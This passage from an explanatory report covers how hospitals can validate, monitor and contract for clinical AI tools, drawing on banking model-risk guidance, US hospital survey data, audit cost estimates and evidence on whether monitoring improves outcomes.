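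**Effective challenge** means that objective experts criticise a model and can get it changed. They need the technical knowledge to find a flaw, enough independence to report it, and enough standing for managers to listen. A junior analyst may have the knowledge and independence but still be unable to delay a launch that the head of lending wants. Many hospitals could challenge their models more effectively. If the committee that chose the sepsis alert also judges the local validation, its members have a reason to be lenient. A better reviewer would be a senior intensive care doctor who had no part in the purchase, working with a statistician.

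**Conceptual soundness** concerns whether the model's design makes sense. Reviewers examine its assumptions, its data and the developer's own tests. For example, if a credit model uses the number of times an applicant has moved house, a reviewer would ask whether this predicts missed payments or mainly identifies young people who rent. If the model's inner workings are too complicated to understand, reviewers can compare it with other models or estimate how much each input matters.

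**Outcomes analysis** compares predictions with what happened. If a model gives 2,000 borrowers an average default risk of 3%, the bank expects 60 defaults. If 100 borrowers default, the bank should look for a cause, because chance alone would usually keep the number between about 45 and 75. It may then recalibrate or rebuild the model.

Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. If the bank starts lending to self-employed people, the model's old results may be a poor guide to how well it works for them, even if the model hasn't changed.

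The guidance is particularly relevant to the dispute in medicine because it covers models that a bank buys. It says that the same principles apply even if the vendor withholds the code, the data or the method. The bank should understand the model's design and development data, validate it with its own staff or outside experts, and monitor its results. It should also document and test any adjustments for its own business. Banking regulators therefore don't treat secrecy as a reason to leave testing to the vendor. A large bank can afford this much more easily than a rural hospital, but the hospital could at least use an outside expert or share one with neighbouring hospitals.

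### What the regulators loosened

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Guidance that examiners used when they criticised banks | No criticism for failing to follow it |
| Main audience | Banks generally | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Frequency | A review of each model at least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, method and changes |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
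| Loss of the vendor | Banks should have a plan | Not mentioned |

Banks never had a legal duty under SR 11-7 to validate a vendor's model, but examiners could put pressure on those that didn't. That pressure is now weaker. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law, and the guidance may also apply to a smaller bank that depends heavily on complex models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, notes that the agency had already told community banks they didn't have to validate their models every year.

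Dropping the fixed yearly review is reasonable because it lets a bank spend less time on a stable, minor model and more on one that has just changed. But a bank could also use that freedom to postpone an inconvenient review, and an examiner would find it harder to object.

The exclusion of generative and agentic AI is harder to defend, because makers change these tools most often. The agencies say the tools are new and evolving rapidly, and that a bank should use its general risk management to decide how to control them. In April, the OCC said the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these tools. Until the agencies issue something more specific, a bank could sensibly apply the four ideas to a generative tool.

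A hospital that copies the banking guidance should redefine model risk as the potential for harm to patients. SR 26-2 defines it as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. Wrongly refusing someone a loan may cost a bank very little, so the bank could manage its model risk well and still treat applicants badly, though other laws deal with discrimination in lending. In a hospital, the size of the budget that a tool affects is a poor measure of the harm it could do to patients.

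### What a purchase contract must secure

A hospital can't rely on regulators for the information it needs, so its contract has to require the vendor to provide it. The hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs. Schabacker wants vendors to supply something like a nutrition label showing whose data they used to build and test the device. The hospital can attach this label to the contract to make the vendor responsible for its accuracy.

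| Term | What to ask for | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Every input, score and alert, in a form that staff can analyse, at no extra charge | The hospital can count alerts but can't calculate sensitivity |
| Notice of changes | What will change and why, with enough time to test it | An update arrives overnight and the old threshold no longer suits it |
| Logs | Inputs as they arrived, output, version, threshold and local settings | Nobody can reproduce a failure |
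| Right to test | Silent running, old and new versions side by side, outside reviewers | The hospital has to rely on the vendor's own figures |
| Right to stop | Suspension at any hour, return to the previous version, no penalty | Managers keep a doubtful tool running because they are paying for it |

The vendor's notice should cover changes to the underlying model, the prompt and the data the tool receives, as well as numbered releases. The vendor can make urgent safety fixes without advance notice if it explains them at once. It should also have to tell the hospital promptly about serious faults at other sites, which the maker of the Therac-25 failed to do.

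The hospital should keep the logs long enough to learn the outcomes and then investigate. Where the vendor hosts the tool, the contract has to specify who keeps the logs and what happens to them when the contract ends. The hospital's right to test the tool should include the right to publish the results. Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results, and a hospital that accepts such a clause can't warn others about problems it finds.

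The hospital must be able to use its right to stop the system in practice. If suspending the sepsis alert also switches off the ward's ordinary vital-signs display, nobody will suspend it at 3 a.m. The contract should require a separate switch that the hospital controls. It should also stop or reduce payments during any suspension that is the vendor's fault, and let the hospital end the contract if the vendor can't fix the problem by an agreed date.

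A minimum level of performance is also useful, but the contract should allow for chance. Suppose it requires a sensitivity of at least 70%, which the hospital measures every six months on 150 septic patients. The measured figure will fall below 70% about 7% of the time if the alert's true sensitivity is 75%, and nearly 90% of the time if it is 65%. One low result should therefore oblige the vendor to investigate, and two in a row should let the hospital end the contract. Two low results in a row would occur less than 1% of the time with a true sensitivity of 75%, and nearly 80% of the time with one of 65%. The hospital should keep the right to suspend the alert immediately, without waiting for these measurements.

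A small hospital may find that a large vendor refuses to negotiate any of this. It can try to buy jointly with other hospitals, or ask for the terms a larger customer has already obtained. If the vendor still won't allow local testing or let the hospital switch the tool off, the hospital should choose another product or go without one.

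## Do organisations do this, and what does it cost?

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI report testing at least some of it on local data, but independent hospitals do much less of this testing than hospitals in large systems. Published figures for this kind of work range from 115 hours of staff time for an audit to more than $200,000 for testing a tool and building it into care. Monitoring clearly finds faults, but the evidence that it prevents harm is mostly indirect.

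### What US hospitals report

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a yearly survey for the federal health department. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic records, up from 66% in 2023. Of those users, 82% had tested at least a few models for accuracy on local data, 74% had tested for bias, and 79% had checked models after deployment. The shares are lower for hospitals that had done this for all or most of their models:

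| | Use predictive AI | Tested most models for accuracy | Tested most for bias | Checked most after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 71% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |

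(The last three columns cover only hospitals that use predictive AI.)

Belonging to a health system seems to matter much more than size for whether a hospital tests accuracy. The gap in testing is 9 percentage points between large and small hospitals, but 35 points between system members and independent hospitals. Some of the 35-point gap may come from the wording, because the question counts tests on data from "your hospital or health system." A 40-bed hospital can answer yes even if the only test used data from patients at a larger hospital in the same system, which isn't local validation for the smaller one.

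Nong and colleagues (2025), who used the 2023 survey, found that local testing was also more common at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that built their own models. Among hospitals that used models, 61% had tested for accuracy and 44% for bias. The 61% isn't comparable with the 82% for 2024, which includes hospitals that had tested only a few models. Between 2023 and 2024, the share that had tested all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias.

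In 2024, 15% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested them for bias. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, report that the share unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8% in a year. Such a large increase may partly reflect a change in how people answered the survey, but a hospital that doesn't know who developed a model doesn't know whom to tell about a fault.

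Hospitals were also less likely to test models for billing and outpatient follow-up than models for clinical care, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Billing was the fastest-growing use in Chang and colleagues' figures, rising from 36% of users to 61%. Nong warns that billing and scheduling tools can create barriers to care. For example, a clinic might double-book patients who are predicted to miss their appointments, which means a longer wait for those who do come.

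### What counts as "evaluated"

The American Hospital Association (2026) survey can't distinguish a careful study from a quick check because it has no question about the test method, the number of patients or how often the hospital repeats the test. A hospital that tested its sepsis alert on 8,000 stays last year could give the same answer as one that read 50 charts three years ago.

Its question on checks after deployment accepts monitoring of "accuracy, bias or impact." *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a project that monitored an AI note-taking tool over 8,527 patient visits. The project team measured documentation time and burnout, but not the accuracy of the notes. A hospital that did the same could truthfully say it monitored the tool.

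The survey probably overstates how much testing hospitals do, because only 51% of them responded in 2024. Huang and colleagues found that non-responders were more often small, rural and outside a hospital system. Both teams gave more weight to responses from under-represented kinds of hospital, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that didn't respond because they had done no testing.

A review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found that none reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians. Yesil (2026) summarises the review in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* and says that nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. He concludes that oversight ends once the software goes live.

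That conclusion goes too far. Researchers who write about building and launching a tool may not describe what the hospital did afterwards, so a formal mechanism could have existed without being reported. Yesil doesn't name the review's authors or explain how they chose the studies. Even if the 12 were a random sample, as many as a quarter of all deployments could have had a formal mechanism. The result is also compatible with the survey, because a hospital can count alerts every month without giving its nurses and doctors a formal part in the monitoring.

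Employers are a useful comparison for hospitals because some must by law publish their tests. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires yearly independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their software, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation. Regulators who want to know whether hospitals test their tools should avoid this loophole by requiring a public list of the tools in use.

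### What testing costs

Stanford researchers audited two models that identify patients who may be near the end of life, and recorded how long the work took (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022, *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models for advance care planning*). They checked accuracy, calibration and results by sex and ethnicity in three care settings. The audit took 115 person-hours, spread over eight to ten months. The researchers saved time by asking clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a given period, instead of waiting to see who died.

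In *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data*, a team at Duke (Sendak, Balu and Schulman, 2017) put the cost of validating a kidney disease tool and integrating it into clinical work at $217,138. Stanford's audit would have cost $11,500 at $100 an hour. Duke's figure is probably so much higher because it includes integration as well as testing. Both figures predate today's coding agents, which should make the programming cheaper, but clinicians still have to read charts.

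The Duke team also estimated that repeating the work at every multi-hospital system in the country would cost $38.8 million. Much of that would be duplication, though some of the work has to happen at each site.

| Work | When the hospital pays | What it can share |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols, contract terms, monitoring software | Once, plus upkeep | Nearly all of it, with any hospital |
| Access to live records | Mostly with the first tool | The code, if hospitals use the same record system |
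| Definition of the outcome | Once per condition | The definition, but not the local diagnoses |
| Local accuracy test and chart review | With each tool and major update | The analyst and the method |
| Staff training and alert response | With each tool and ward | Teaching materials |
| Monitoring | Every year for each tool | The software and some of the analysis |

Suppose a hospital spends 1,000 hours on setup, 120 hours testing each tool and 60 hours a year monitoring each one. Over five years, a hospital with 20 tools would spend 9,400 hours, or 470 per tool, while one with two tools would spend 1,840 hours, or 920 per tool. These numbers are invented, but any large fixed cost puts small buyers at the same disadvantage. Monitoring takes 300 hours per tool over the five years, more than twice as long as the initial test, so a budget that ends at launch omits most of the work on each tool.

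Audit time is harder to plan for generative tools because staff can invent new uses themselves. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a health system whose staff ran 752 reusable tasks a total of 15,322 times. Only two completed central review for system-wide use. Giving each task a 115-hour audit would take about 86,000 hours, or nearly 50 people working full-time for a year.

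The paper recommends letting staff write tasks freely, logging everything, and reviewing a task more closely as more people use it. This is practical, though the evidence covers only 29 days after the tool opened to the whole system. The number of users shouldn't be the only criterion, because a task that one oncologist uses to summarise chemotherapy doses could do more harm than a popular one that tidies up letters.

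### How small sites can cope

Small hospitals can share the work, let the vendor do some of it, or buy fewer tools. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the healthcare sector asked the US health department for support in evaluating AI tools.

A shared test service could test each product once on a large, varied set of records and publish the results. Small hospitals could then reject poor products at almost no cost. The main weakness is that the service uses data from elsewhere, so its tests can't show that a particular hospital's laboratory reports lactate in a different unit.

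Hospitals in a **regional network** can share an analyst and pool their cases. Eight clinics that each see 30 septic patients a year would together have 240 cases, about as many as a precise test of sensitivity needs. But one clinic's failure can be missed in a pooled figure. If sensitivity fell to 40% at one clinic and stayed at 80% at the others, the pooled figure would be 75%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The network should check each clinic's data feed and alert counts separately, and use the pooled cases to test the tool itself.

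**Vendor-run tests on local data** may be the cheapest option. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from the company that supplied their electronic records, and that company may already have a connection to the data it needs. However, the vendor wants its product to pass. A hospital can reduce the risk of bias by setting the pass criteria before the test and asking a clinician to check a random sample of the vendor's answers, including patients the tool didn't flag.

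**Buying fewer tools** doesn't require anyone else's cooperation. A hospital with 120 hours a year for monitoring could check two tools properly at 60 hours each, but not ten at 12 hours each. If it buys only two, its patients miss out on any others that would have helped them. This is still the best starting point for a hospital with no analyst, because it can add tools later as it finds partners.

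### Does monitoring improve outcomes?

Monitoring has found faults, including the failures on a new type of CT machine at the Mayo Clinic and the scoring errors in the prison risk tool PATTERN. But finding a fault helps only if someone can fix it, and years of reviews haven't closed PATTERN's racial gaps.

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, argues that researchers should spend less effort making the case for monitoring and more working out how to do it. It lists open questions, such as which measures should trigger action. Answering them would help hospitals, but researchers should also test whether monitoring makes patients safer.

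Surgery provides some of the best indirect evidence that monitoring can improve outcomes. Duclos, Chollet and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts to reduce major adverse events in patients*, randomly assigned 40 French surgical departments to track their own results on control charts or continue as usual. The trial included 155,362 adults who had digestive surgery. Major adverse events, such as deaths and repeat operations, fell by 0.9 percentage points more in the departments with charts (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.4), or about one fewer for every 114 patients.

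This is strong evidence that monitoring can prevent harm when the people who see the charts can change what they do. The evidence is weaker for AI because a hospital often has to wait for a vendor to correct a model, whereas a surgical team can change its own practice. In a similar trial, researchers could randomly assign hospitals that use the same sepsis alert to close monitoring or ordinary fault reporting, then compare how long faults lasted and how many patients they affected.

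Until someone runs such a trial, a hospital can make a rough estimate. In the earlier example of a hospital with 25 septic patients a month, a data fault caused five extra misses a month. Suppose such a fault occurs once every five years. Detecting it after one month instead of six would prevent 25 misses. If an alert lowers a septic patient's risk of death by 3 percentage points, the 25 additional alerts would prevent about 0.75 deaths. At 60 hours a year, monitoring takes 300 hours over the five years, or 400 hours per death prevented, which is a good use of staff time.

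The same calculation for a clinic with a tenth as many patients gives 4,000 hours per death prevented, which is a strong reason to share the work. If the alert doesn't help patients, keeping it accurate prevents no deaths. Monitoring is therefore worth most for tools with good evidence of benefit, which few AI devices have. For other tools, the hospital may gain more from finding out whether they help and switching them off if they don't.

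### Can the requirements do more harm than good?

If a tool works, delaying it also leads to avoidable deaths. In the same hospital, an alert with 80% sensitivity would flag about 20 septic patients and prevent 0.6 deaths a month. An eight-month wait for local validation would mean about five more deaths. This is a serious argument against slow approval, but it depends on the alert reducing deaths, and a hospital usually doesn't know beforehand whether it will. If the alert has no effect, waiting causes no extra deaths and spares nurses thousands of false alarms.

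Much of the delay may also be avoidable. Stanford's 115 hours are about three weeks of full-time work for one person, yet the audit took most of a year. A hospital can shorten the delay by arranging access to its records before it chooses a product, and by running the silent trial while it trains staff.

Heavy requirements can also favour large institutions, which can spread the fixed costs over more tools and patients. In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a certification for the responsible use of AI that covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and staff training, according to HIT Consultant (2026). It is voluntary, but if insurers or patients began to expect it, a rural hospital might give up a useful tool because it couldn't afford the paperwork. The Paragon Health Institute, which published Coleman and Pencina's proposal for targeted monitoring, also presents the proposal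 as a way to avoid regulatory capture, in which regulated companies bend the rules to their own advantage.

It would be better to require cheap checks at every hospital than to exempt small ones altogether, which would leave their patients with the least protection from a faulty tool. For example, each hospital could test the data feed daily, count alerts weekly and name a person who can switch the tool off. Regulators could reserve full local studies for high-risk tools, and let small hospitals meet that requirement by pooling cases through a network.
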